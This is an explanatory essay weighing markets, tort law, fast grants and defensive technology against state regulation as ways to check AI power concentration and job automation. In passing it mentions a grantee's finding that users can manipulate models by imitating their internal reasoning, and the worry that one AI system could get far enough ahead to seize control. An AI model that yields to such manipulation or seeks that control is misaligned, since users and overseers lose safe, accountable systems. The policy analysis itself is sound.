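# Can Voluntary AI Development Prevent Harmful Concentration of Power and Automation of People Without State Coercion?

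## What counts as coercion, and what the voluntary routes must prevent

Much of the debate over how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some people want governments to license, inspect or restrict these companies by law. Others think that competition, private funding, defensive technology and agreements between companies can protect the public without such laws, and that a state with power over AI could be more dangerous than the companies. Critics answer that a voluntary arrangement cannot stop a company that declines to take part. How far the two sides disagree depends on what they mean by coercion and which harms they want to prevent.

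### Who could stop a release without the law

Suppose a company has trained a new AI system and plans to release it next month. Many people fear it will put them out of work, help criminals, or give the company's owners too much influence. Nobody outside the company has agreed to the release, and no law forbids it.

Several groups could still obstruct the release. Customers can refuse to buy, and staff can refuse to work on the system or resign. Hale (1923) described both powers in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*. A factory owner's customers can withhold their cash and his workers can withhold their labour, and he often gives way to avoid the loss. Investors can decline to put in more money, and those with voting shares can try to replace the directors. Insurers can refuse cover or price it so high that the release is no longer profitable. Rivals can win customers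 with a safer product, though they may just as well rush out a dangerous one.

All of these people have leverage over the company only because it needs something from them. A company with several years' cash can do without customers for a while and can replace staff who leave. People who have no dealings with it can only complain, though complaint has some force. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought social stigma could be as effective as law, since people might as well be in prison as be unable to earn their bread. But he made an exception, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, for people who do not depend on the good will of others. A well-funded developer may be in that position.

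### Coercion, voluntary routes and imposition

From here on, state coercion means using laws backed by fines, seizure or prison to make someone act or refrain from acting. A voluntary route is any way of steering AI that binds only those who agree to it, such as competition, grants, pledges and contracts. Imposition means exposing people to an AI system, or to its risks, without their agreement, as the company in the example does to everyone else.

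Philosophers usually define coercion more broadly. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, and distinguishes it from persuasion and manipulation. The most influential modern analysis is Robert Nozick's, from 1969. In simplified form, one party coerces another when it wants to prevent some action, credibly threatens to make that action worse for the other party, and the other party holds back partly for that reason. These conditions don't require a state, and read literally they seem to cover customers who threaten a boycott and get their way. But a company facing a boycott can still release its system and bear the loss, whereas officials can take away its computers if a court forbids the release.

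A company that releases a feared system imposes it on the public, but it threatens nobody and demands nothing, so on Nozick's account it does not coerce the public, however angry people may be. Impositions are very common. Anyone who drives a car puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. Libertarians, who treat individual freedom as the highest political value, have argued about how far people can object to such impositions. If people have absolute rights over their own bodies, even a harmless speck of soot that lands on someone without permission violates those rights, and hardly anyone could do anything without committing a similar violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* gives the philosopher Eric Mack's reply that a sensible theory of rights leaves people some "elbow room". So anyone who wants to stop a release by force has to show that the imposition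 is serious.

### Where the line is disputed

Contracts count as a voluntary route because they bind only those who sign, but they still depend on the state. If two developers agree to delay their next models and one breaks the agreement, the other can sue, and the court has the state's power behind it. Libertarians generally accept this. *Libertarianism* (2011), in the International Encyclopedia of Political Science, explains their reasoning that people who sign a contract have consented to coercion if they fail to perform. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought agreements were impossible without such force, because whoever performs first needs some assurance that the other side will follow, and words alone do not provide it.

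Tort suits, in which people sue for harm caused by someone they have no contract with, are harder to classify. The defendant never agreed to anything, so a tort judgment is state coercion under the definition above, but most libertarians accept it. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Murray Rothbard, for decades the leading American libertarian, called law the social embodiment of violence and wanted to reserve it for physical invasions of a person or their property. He thought people could shun someone for lying, ingratitude or nastiness, but should not call in the law. A person can thus oppose "coercion" in AI policy and still want courts to make a careless developer pay.

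Some people who want light regulation object even to tort liability. Kevin Frazier, whom Weil (2025) answers in *The Case for AI Liability*, argued that the norms around AI were too new for existing tort law and that a patchwork of state liability rules would hurt smaller developers. Other writers think tort law is too weak, because it normally acts after the damage, which is little use if the damage is enormous. Lawfare, a legal publication, has published the view that tort suits should play an important but subsidiary part in governing frontier AI. Ramakrishnan (2026) goes further, calling liability after the fact inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and wants rules that apply before harm occurs. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* takes a middle position, arguing that since nobody can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, courts should make developers pay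 for creating the risk of one when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

Hale himself went further than any of these, arguing that the market itself involves state coercion. When the government protects property, he wrote, it not only prevents violence but also forces everyone else to keep their hands off the thing owned, even those who would use it peacefully. By this reasoning, the company in the example already relies on state force to keep other people from taking its model or using its computers. Leaving the company alone would then be one use of state power among others.

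The philosopher Matt Zwolinski thinks Hale's argument proves too much. The right to refuse a kidney donation also rests on law and also narrows someone else's options, so on Hale's reasoning a person who keeps both kidneys coerces the dying patient who needs one. In *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski (2026) argues that if coercion is everywhere, we can no longer use the word to pick out what deserves criticism. He concedes that property is coercive in a descriptive sense, and proposes asking how much the coercion matters in each case. It matters a great deal in a company town with one employer, but often does not in a competitive market with a decent safety net.

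This seems the better way to use Hale's point. Losing customers is different from going to prison, and a definition of coercion that blurs the difference doesn't help much in choosing a policy. But Hale was right that other laws still apply when there is no law specific to AI.

The table lists the main means, ordered roughly from those that leave a developer the most choice to those that leave it the least.

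| Means | What happens to a developer that says no | Is it state coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and public criticism | Its reputation may suffer | No |
| Pledges | Nothing, apart from embarrassment if it signs and then breaks its word | No |
| Grants and rival products | It faces stronger alternatives | No, if donors pay; public grants rest on taxes |
| Boycotts, resignations, refusal to invest or insure | It loses money, staff or cover | No |
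| Contracts | Nothing, unless it has signed; then a court can make it pay | Only against those who signed |
| Tort suits | A court makes it pay for harm it has caused | Yes, usually after the harm |
| Injunctions and regulation | A court or agency orders it to stop, test or change the system, and penalises refusal | Yes, often before the harm |
| Prohibition | Officials can seize equipment and prosecute people | Yes |

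### Concentration of power

The first harm a voluntary route must prevent is concentration of power, in which a few people or bodies gain control over the economy, government or the use of force and others cannot check them. The lack of checks is the most important part of this definition. A company that grows large because people like its product has not harmed anyone by growing. In Rothbard's example, a seller of razor blades loses business when a competitor brings out a better blade. The loss is real, but no one has a right to customers who prefer something else. An AI company that wins most of a market this way is ordinary progress, as long as customers can leave, rivals can enter, and courts and voters can still constrain the company.

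Economic concentration becomes harmful when those exits close. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) describe a loop in which more data leads to better models, which attract more users, who generate more data. They worry that people may come to need AI systems for banking or healthcare as they now need a phone number, with a handful of companies controlling access. Critics of libertarianism say that a monopolist, or an employer whose workers have nowhere else to go, coerces people as surely as a government does. Libertarians typically deny this. Whether or not it is coercion, people in that position have lost the means to refuse, which the voluntary routes rely on.

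Political concentration can start with a company that turns wealth into influence over lawmakers, or with the state itself. Grey and Segerie point to governments that use AI for surveillance and to automate administrative decisions that once involved some human discretion. Military concentration could come from autonomous weapons. A ruler who depends on soldiers needs many people to obey, and some of them may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could remove that check. Those who distrust state control of AI can cite John Locke, who in the seventeenth century was warier of rulers than of ordinary people living without government, because rulers can organise violence on a scale that individuals cannot. Any power a government takes to restrain AI companies therefore also needs to be checked.

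### Automation of people

Automation of people means replacing people's work or judgement with AI so that they may lose income, bargaining power or a say in decisions. Replacing work is often harmless and welcome, as when washing machines replaced washing clothes by hand. If a machine takes over one task and the worker moves to another at similar pay, society has more goods and nobody loses standing. Automation harms the people it displaces when they have no comparable work to move to and no other source of income.

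Lost income is only part of the harm. Grey and Segerie argue that people who lose economic leverage also lose political and social influence, as control over production passes to those who own the AI. Hale's account of the factory helps explain why. Beyond what the owner gave out of kindness or duty, his workers got more than bare subsistence because they could threaten to leave, and that threat has no force if AI can do their work. This would also weaken one of the checks in the opening example, since a developer whose AI systems do most of the research has less to fear from researchers who resign.

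The replacement of judgement is subtler. Cosmos Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* illustrates the concern from within the voluntary camp. The institute, which launched in 2024 and says it has funded over 150 projects, supports people who build AI tools that protect human autonomy, meaning a cultivated capacity for self-direction. It hopes some tools will help people think critically so that they do not outsource deliberation. Using a calculator or a route planner hardly threatens self-direction, because the user chose the goal and can ignore the answer. A lender's software is different if it refuses a loan and the applicant can neither learn the reason nor appeal to a person. In that case, someone else has automated a judgement about the applicant, who may never have agreed to it.

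### Externalities, public goods and holdouts

Three ideas from economics explain why voluntary dealing might fail to prevent these harms even when everyone involved is behaving sensibly.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Rothbard discusses an example from the economist Ronald Coase, in which smoke from a railway engine does $100,000 of damage to a farmer's crops and a device to stop the smoke costs $80,000. If the railway must pay for the damage, it buys the device. If the railway has the right to emit smoke, the farmer buys the device, because either of them would rather spend $80,000 than lose $100,000. Either way, the smoke stops without a regulator. Rothbard objected that the farmer might love his orchard and value it at $1 million, but be unable to raise that sum if the law put the burden on him. In *For a New Liberty*, his libertarian manifesto,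 Rothbard also recounts how victims of smoke could win court orders to stop it until nineteenth-century judges weakened that protection.

Coase's result assumes that people can bargain without transaction costs. That is nearly true for one railway and one farmer, but far from true for an AI developer and the millions of people its system might affect. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, grant that developers have strong reasons to avoid disasters that would ruin their reputations. But they argue that the most serious risks, such as those to national security or democratic stability, are externalities that markets handle poorly.

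A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so too few people pay. The usual example is a lighthouse, since every passing ship can see the light and each shipowner would prefer that the others fund it. Even Thomas Nixon Carver, the free-market economist Hale was attacking, left lighthouses to the government. Published AI safety research is also a public good, because any developer can use it, including those that contributed nothing.

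A holdout is a developer that refuses to join a voluntary arrangement, or leaves it. If six boats are fishing a lake whose stocks are running low and five crews agree to stop for a season, the sixth can carry on and catch more than usual because the others have stopped. The five then have a reason to resume fishing, and the agreement may collapse even though most of the crews wanted it to last. Developers that agree to delay a risky system face a similar temptation if one competitor keeps going, and some people conclude that only a state can bind them all.

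We can test each voluntary route by asking whether it would still work if one well-funded developer held out. A poorly funded developer would soon need customers, lenders and insurers, who could pressure it to comply. This test is demanding, and it must apply to laws too, since a developer may move abroad or win over the officials meant to control it. It also fits some harms better than others. One refusal may be enough to release a dangerous system or give a single company power that nobody can check. But mass replacement of workers could happen without any holdout, through thousands of employers each making a reasonable decision to cut costs, so for that harm the test must also cover the firms that buy from developers.

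## The case for leaving AI development to the market

Supporters of a market approach want companies to build and release AI systems without asking permission. Customers would then decide which systems succeed, and courts would deal with harm after it happens. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, promotes this policy as "permissionless innovation", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told a congressional subcommittee that Europe's approach is "regulate-first" and America's is "try-first". He credits the American approach with the country's lead in computing. He said that Congress let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s, and that no state commission ever licensed computers.

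Four arguments support this policy, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

### Customers who can leave

Suppose a company sells an AI system that prepares tax returns, and the system makes expensive mistakes. Customers hear from the tax office, complain, and move to a rival, which now has a reason to advertise its accuracy. The company loses money until it fixes the fault, and investors who see sales falling press the managers to fix it. All this happens without a regulator having to find the fault in the software or decide how accurate tax software should be.

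The economist James Broughel calls this "regulation by markets" in *Rules for Robots*, which he wrote in 2023 as a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank. He argues that companies often have strong incentives to fix problems that threaten their income or reputation, and he thinks this pressure is usually faster and better calibrated than government regulation.

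The market can correct a faulty product only if customers notice the fault, trace it to the product, and have an alternative. Tax software meets the first two conditions because the tax office sends customers a letter about errors in their returns. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications may never learn that it turned away good candidates, and the candidates aren't the software's customers.

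### Many experiments instead of one plan

Nobody knows the best way to make a very capable AI system safe. Supporters of the market see this as a reason to let many companies try. If ten companies use ten different methods, some will fail, and the others can avoid their mistakes. If a government chooses one method for everyone, a flaw in it affects every system at once. The flaw may also take longer to find, because there is nothing to compare the method with.

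Waiting for certainty can also do harm. Broughel cites golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and he argues that the delay led to countless deaths in poor countries.

Broughel then compares two strategies for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Prevention relies on rules made in advance, while resilience relies on markets and the wealth they create to cope with problems as they appear. He judges resilience the better choice in four of eight scenarios and prevention clearly better in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default.

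This is less persuasive than it looks, because in two of the four scenarios that favour resilience, AGI is either impossible or harmless, and in the other two he assumes that no policy can work. The remaining four scenarios cover every case in which AGI is dangerous and a policy could work, and his framework leaves the choice open in all four.

Some writers who expect AI to transform the economy think many competing AI firms would be safer than one supervised project. They expect progress to come from thousands of firms buying services from one another, so that no company or AI system gets far enough ahead to seize control. They also expect competition to limit how much any one AI system could take for itself, and think a failure would be less likely to spread. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia*, a libertarian critique of a proposal for chip tracking and compulsory kill switches in AI hardware,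 argues that central control creates a single point that could be corrupted or collapse. But it concedes that central control works better in a short, acute crisis.

A single project also faces a more practical objection. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that a nationalised effort could employ foreign citizens, who make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading companies.

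The argument from many experiments is strong when failures are small enough to learn from, but much weaker when a single failure can cause a disaster. Suppose each of ten developers has an independent 1% chance per year of releasing something catastrophic. The chance that all ten will do it in a given year is negligible, but the chance that at least one will is almost 10%. Having many developers protects people from a mistake that everyone would otherwise share, but it also raises the chance that at least one developer makes a disastrous mistake of its own.

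Broughel accepts part of this. He says strict oversight can make sense when a risk is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he would consider it reasonable for the law to restrict access to AI software that was likely to give people easy access to methods of producing dangerous pathogens.

### What regulators cannot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek described the knowledge problem in 1945, when he argued against central economic planning. He said that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns local circumstances that government planners never learn about. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them don't know about the closure.

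Regulators writing rules for AI in hospitals face a similar problem. To judge whether a system is safe enough, they would need to know which of its errors doctors usually catch, how tired the doctors are, and how many mistakes people made before the system arrived. Staff at each hospital know some of this, and the answers may change with the next version of the software. Regulators therefore tend to regulate something easier to measure. Broughel makes this criticism of a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. He says the letter proposed limiting the growth of computing power with little evidence that more computing power means more risk.

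The speed of innovation makes the problem worse. RealClearPolicy's *Regulation and the Case for Permissionless Innovation* (2025) summarizes Thierer's view that innovators build the future before most policymakers can regulate it. In September 2025, Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the United States. He warned that companies could face dozens of different definitions of terms such as "high risk".

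But Hayek mainly argued against officials directing production. He thought general rules, such as a ban on certain poisonous substances, were compatible with competition. Prices also leave out externalities, such as the harm to strangers when a new AI system makes their computers easier to attack.

The government may know more than companies do about some dangers. Thierer acknowledges this in arguing that federal rather than state officials should oversee the most capable models, partly because federal officials have technical expertise and classified intelligence that state officials lack. The knowledge problem is therefore a better objection to detailed rules about everyday uses of AI than to rules about weapons or hacking.

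### Rules that protect incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers its regulator for its own benefit. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, set out the standard theory in 1971. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each per year and brings three companies an extra $100 million in total. Few customers will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, but each company can afford lobbyists and lawyers. Over time, officials hear far more from the companies than from the customers, and the rule survives.

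Rules can also favour large companies without any lobbying. If complying with a law costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while a start-up may be unable to pay. Thierer quotes Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about how government works, as saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". Unwritten rules can be worse. James Pethokoukis, in *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, complains of an informal national-security review that can delay a model with little public explanation. He calls this dicey for a wealthy developer and impossible for a start-up that releases open models.

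Supporters of the market conclude that the state is the main source of lasting monopoly. When a dominant company in a free market raises its prices, rivals have a reason to enter and undercut it. But if rivals need a licence, and the dominant company helped write the conditions, a better product may not be enough to get them in. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, warning that large AI companies could use fears about AI to obtain a government-protected cartel. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, has similarly warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

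The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to be suspicious when a large developer asks for a licensing law, but companies also lobby against regulation. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator*, written by a supporter of regulation, says that Andreessen created Leading the Future, which has spent significant money lobbying against AI rules. If industry lobbying makes a policy suspect, it should make leaving AI unregulated suspect too. And even if officials never protected any company from competition, a company might keep its lead because few others can afford enough chips.

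The danger also depends on the kind of rule. A licensing office can refuse applicants, so companies have a lot to gain by influencing it. A law that makes every developer pay for damage gives officials less power to favor particular companies. Broughel himself regards registration and certification as less burdensome than licensing, and suggests that any licensing system should expire unless there is strong evidence that it works.

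### How far its supporters go

According to Persuasion, Andreessen and David Sacks, who both advised the Trump administration, oppose any form of AI regulation. This is an opponent's summary, and most others who make these arguments accept more law than it suggests.

In R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman criticise a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. They object to its open-ended pause on AI development, its prison sentences of up to 20 years, and its new federal department to monitor and control the technology. In June 2026, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026), Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute also criticised the government for escalating its intervention against the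 developer Anthropic. They said the objection held even for people who disagree with Anthropic's regulatory strategy.

But he still wants the federal government to have a role in AI. He warned in *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”* that European regulation and state mandates could both constrain American developers, and he wants Congress to override state laws on frontier models. A federal standards body would then oversee the safety of those models.

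After six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, President Trump told reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." The text he signed is more cautious, saying that turning the companies' commitments into law may make sense over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The policy has also shifted since June, when the president ordered a voluntary system for government scrutiny of frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

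| Who | What they oppose | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Thierer | State laws on frontier models, a pause, a federal AI department | Federal oversight, ordinary law after harm, perhaps disclosure or liability rules |
| Broughel | Licences without strong evidence that they work | Existing law, and strict limits on likely, devastating and irreversible risks |
| Ball | Nationalisation, licensing and most other AI regulation | A light touch, with private bodies checking safety claims |
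| Pethokoukis | Opaque reviews before release | Targeted rules for government systems, sensitive data and major platforms |
| Trump administration | Sweeping new federal legislation | Strict enforcement of existing law, and perhaps new law later |

None of the positions in the table rules out all state coercion. Their main objection is to officials deciding in advance who may build or release a system, and some allow even that in some cases.

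The case also depends on how capable people expect AI to become. Pethokoukis would treat AI companies as normal businesses provided very advanced AI is not near, and he cites a survey in which five out of six AI technologists expected that it was not. Ball no longer thinks the approach that worked for the internet will be enough. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". But after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, he wrote that laissez-faire was unlikely to work either.

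### Harm to people who are not customers

Customers have good reason to punish a company that harms them, but less reason to punish one that harms someone else. Suppose a developer sells an AI system that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Most customers use it to fix their own programs, while a few criminals use it to break into hospitals. Both groups get what they paid for. The patients whose operations are cancelled aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. A rival that removes the dangerous ability may even lose sales, because customers use the same ability to fix their programs.

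Some customers will leave a company for moral reasons. But if the safer product is worse or more expensive, each customer who switches gets a worse deal, while strangers receive most of the benefit. Supporters of the market reply that a company also has to worry about its reputation, its investors, its staff and the ordinary law.

Reputation can protect strangers when people know which company caused the harm and care enough to act. Anthropic, for example, judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. No licensing law required this. It is hard to say how much of the decision came from concern for the company's reputation and how much from its managers' beliefs. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in Persuasion, was glad that Anthropic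 was the company with the model, but did not want to rely on voluntary testing by a "less ethical CEO".

Investors care about harm to strangers if the company is likely to pay for it, but only up to the amount they could lose, which limited liability caps at what they have invested. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. Releasing a new model would add $2 billion to its value, but carries a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the gain. Even if a catastrophe would bankrupt the company, the shareholders' expected loss is only about $1 billion, 1% of the company's value, so the release still looks profitable to them.

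*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece in favour of licensing, makes the same point about limited liability and also argues that investors may resist a pause even if a company's own safety researchers recommend one. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, and a company with commitments that large needs its revenue to keep growing.

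Staff at AI companies often know about a danger to the public before anyone outside does, and they can threaten to resign over it. But some evidently don't think their influence is enough. R Street Institute's *AI Governance and Open Models* (2026) notes that employees at several leading AI companies have called for more government and international oversight.

Contract law helps a bank whose AI supplier breaks its security promises, but it usually doesn't help people outside the contract. Tort law does cover them, and it also strengthens the other forms of pressure. If the hospitals in the example can sue the developer and win, the harm becomes a cost to the company. Investors then have a financial reason to prevent it, and the company may pass some of the cost on to customers through higher prices.

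So the market side's best answer on harm to strangers relies on courts that can force a company to pay. This works well when victims can trace the harm to one developer and the developer can afford to pay for it. In the shareholder example, a court could order the company to pay $1 trillion, but the victims would recover at most a tenth of it. Supporters of the market disagree even about smaller cases. Thierer wants to rely on generally applicable laws after harm occurs, while Ball complains in Hyperdimensional that American tort law is moving towards letting judges and juries second-guess how companies design their algorithms.

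Third parties can also protect themselves. A hospital that repairs its software is safer from attackers, whichever developer's AI system they use. This fits Broughel's preference for resilience and doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. But a small hospital may be unable to pay for the work, and too few companies may fund repairs to widely shared software, because those repairs are a public good.

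## The case for funding alternatives: fast grants and defensive technology

Supporters of funded alternatives think that people may not need to forbid a harmful AI system if better tools exist to protect them from it, and that donors can pay for those tools when customers won't. For example, if a small hospital can't afford to repair its software, donors can fund a free program that finds and fixes the weaknesses. A hacking model then does less damage, without anyone coercing the model's developer.

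Better tools could also spread power. Suppose a law firm rents its AI from one of three large companies, and all three double their prices. If there is a good open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the firm can switch to it. Because customers can switch, the large companies have a reason to keep prices down even for those who stay.

Both examples depend on someone building the tool. Commercial developers may not, because a repair that everyone can copy brings in little money. Governments and large foundations are often slow to decide. Fast grants are meant to fill this gap. They are small awards that a funder decides on in days or weeks, with little paperwork.

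### From application to prototype

Cosmos Institute, the funder that wants AI to strengthen people's capacity for self-direction, runs one such programme. Under the 2026 terms in its *Cosmos Grants are back!*, anyone can apply, with or without credentials. A programmer could, for example, propose a tool that helps people question an AI system's advice. Applicants hear back in about four weeks. Those who succeed typically get between $1,000 and $10,000 and have 90 days to build a working prototype. The institute also introduces them to other builders and researchers, and they may get more money later. A failed prototype uses up three months of work and a few thousand dollars of donors' money.

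Speed matters because AI changes quickly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. A proposal to study how a particular chatbot influences its users could be out of date by then.

Small awards make quick decisions reasonable. A funder considering a $5 million grant has to check the budget and the applicant's record, because a mistake would be expensive. If it divides $1 million into awards of $10,000, it can back 100 projects. Even if 95 fail, it has spent only $200,000 per success. The funder can therefore take a chance on unknown people and on ideas that most reviewers would reject.

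But while $10,000 might support a programmer as she builds a first version of the tool, it won't pay her to maintain it for years, test it in hospitals and persuade thousands of them to install it. The tool protects hardly anyone until somebody does that work.

### What fast grants did for COVID-19 research

The best-documented precedent is Fast Grants, a medical research funding program that Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen started in 2020. They worried that American scientists were waiting too long for money to study COVID-19 (Stiffman, 2023, *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*). Fast Grants reused some of the systems from Emergent Ventures, Cowen's existing program of quick grants to individuals with ambitious ideas. Emergent Ventures backs people in so many fields that its results are hard to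 add up, but its method has spread, and Cosmos Institute names Emergent Ventures as an inspiration.

*What we learned doing Fast Grants* (a16z, 2021) is the founders' account of the program. They designed a form that scientists could complete in under 30 minutes. They expected a few hundred applications at most, but received 4,000 serious ones within a week. Twenty reviewers eventually handled more than 6,000. At least three reviewers read each funded application, but a project could succeed with only one or two enthusiastic supporters. The first applicants heard back within 48 hours, and later ones within two weeks.

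Fast Grants raised over $50 million and made more than 260 awards of $10,000 to $500,000. The average was about $190,000, much more than Cosmos usually awards.

The founders later surveyed the recipients. About 64% said their work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. These impressive figures come from people who had received the money, and the founders were cautious about them. They thought most recipients might eventually have found funding elsewhere, and their best guess was that Fast Grants had brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. They also said the program hadn't affected what mattered most, which was when vaccines arrived.

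When nasal swabs were scarce, a team at Yale used a grant to show that saliva tests could work as well. The founders say their grants to sequencing laboratories helped increase American monitoring of new variants roughly sixfold around the start of 2021.

Drug trials went less well. Fast Grants offered to fund several, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and administrators were slow to approve them. A tool to protect hospitals from hackers could run into similar trouble, because donors can get it built quickly but can't make a hospital's managers install it.

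Privately funded research also had a lot of public help. The founders praise Operation Warp Speed, the American government's vaccine programme, and credit earlier NIH grants for a protein design that two of the vaccines used. The NIH spends nearly $50 billion a year, about a thousand times what Fast Grants raised in total. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that many efforts to improve science have been well intentioned but lacked good evidence that they worked.

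### What AI grants have produced

Nosek's complaint applies even more to AI grants. Cosmos Institute backed 80 projects in its largest round so far. Several directly address concentration of power or the automation of people. One team is trying to compress neural networks so that AI can run on personal hardware, which could make people less dependent on a few companies. Another project tests whether legislators who use AI still exercise independent judgement.

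Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants* lists the outcomes of some earlier prototypes. The builder of Thought Refractor, which turns written text into diagrams, founded a start-up based on it. A grantee who showed how users can manipulate models by imitating their internal reasoning won an OpenAI contest for finding such flaws. Others published papers at well-known conferences.

These are all outputs, and none of them shows that power has become less concentrated or that fewer people have lost their say. Better evidence on power would be small companies dropping a dominant supplier because they could now run a compressed model themselves. On the automation of judgement, evidence might come from Priori, a prototype that displays the choices behind an AI system's answer and lets users change them. It would need to show that people who used Priori caught more bad advice than people who didn't. Priori's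 builder is now studying its influence on autonomy with another grantee, which may produce such evidence. A successful start-up doesn't prove much either way, because its founder could sell it to one of the large developers.

OpenAI tried fast grants on a larger scale in December 2023, when it and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It offered between $100,000 and $2 million to university laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. The grants supported the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had led since July 2023. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to new products. Researchers outside the company could still publish their findings, but the people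 inside OpenAI with the most reason to use them had left, and AI developers remain free to ignore the safer methods that grants pay for.

Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Peter Thiel and Schmidt gave money to Fast Grants, and Musk and Zuckerberg control companies that develop AI. People who fear that a few technology billionaires are becoming too powerful may not want the same billionaires to decide which remedies get money.

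### Buterin's plan for defensive technology

A fast-grant programme still needs a way to decide which technologies to support. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed one in *My techno-optimism* (2023), his response to a manifesto by Marc Andreessen in praise of technology and markets. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he didn't think profit-maximising companies would automatically build the right things. His alternative, d/acc, is to speed up technologies that defend people and spread power. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential (advancing some technologies faster than others).

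Buterin's main argument is political. Switzerland has kept a very decentralised government partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. People on an open plain have more reason to accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them. He thinks technology can provide some of the same protection as mountains. If scientists can make vaccines quickly, a government has less reason to confine people during an epidemic. If computers are hard to break into, it has less reason to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

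He divides defence into four areas:

| Area | Example of a threat | Defences Buterin favours | Who would have to adopt them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | War cuts off supplies and communications | Satellite internet, local production of essentials | Households, towns and utilities |
| Biological | An engineered virus | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection, open-source vaccines | Building owners and health services |
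| Cyber | Theft by hacking | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, replacements for passwords | Device makers, companies and users |
| Information | Misleading posts | Community Notes, a system on X for adding corrections | Social media companies and users |

People agree more easily on who the attacker is in cyber defence than in information defence. Almost everyone would call someone who empties a stranger's account a thief, but people often disagree about which posts are misleading. Community Notes therefore shows corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve of, so no official has to decide what is true.

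The defences in the table have an advantage over pledges and contracts because they don't need an AI developer's consent. Air filters, for example, work whether or not every developer cooperates. But the programme has to persuade thousands of building owners to install them, and each owner pays the full cost while visitors and neighbours get much of the benefit.

The research also needs funding. In *Vitalik's new article*, a republished version of his follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) accepts that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary ways of making money. One of his remedies is quadratic funding, which gives a project with many small donors more than a project that raised the same amount from one rich donor. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the result. If 100 people give $1 each, the project is due (100 × √1)², or $10,000. If one person gives $100,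 the project is due (√100)², or $100. A central fund pays the difference between the donations and the amount due, or part of it if money is short. This reduces billionaires' influence over which projects win, although someone still has to fill the fund.

Buterin acknowledges the criticism that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest, in which a highly visible app beats the obscure software it depends on. Quadratic funding also has no way to account for harm, so a perfectly neutral scheme would fund both sides of a war. When Buterin suggested that donors to an Ethereum programme should be able to pay to reduce a project's funding, many people hated the idea.

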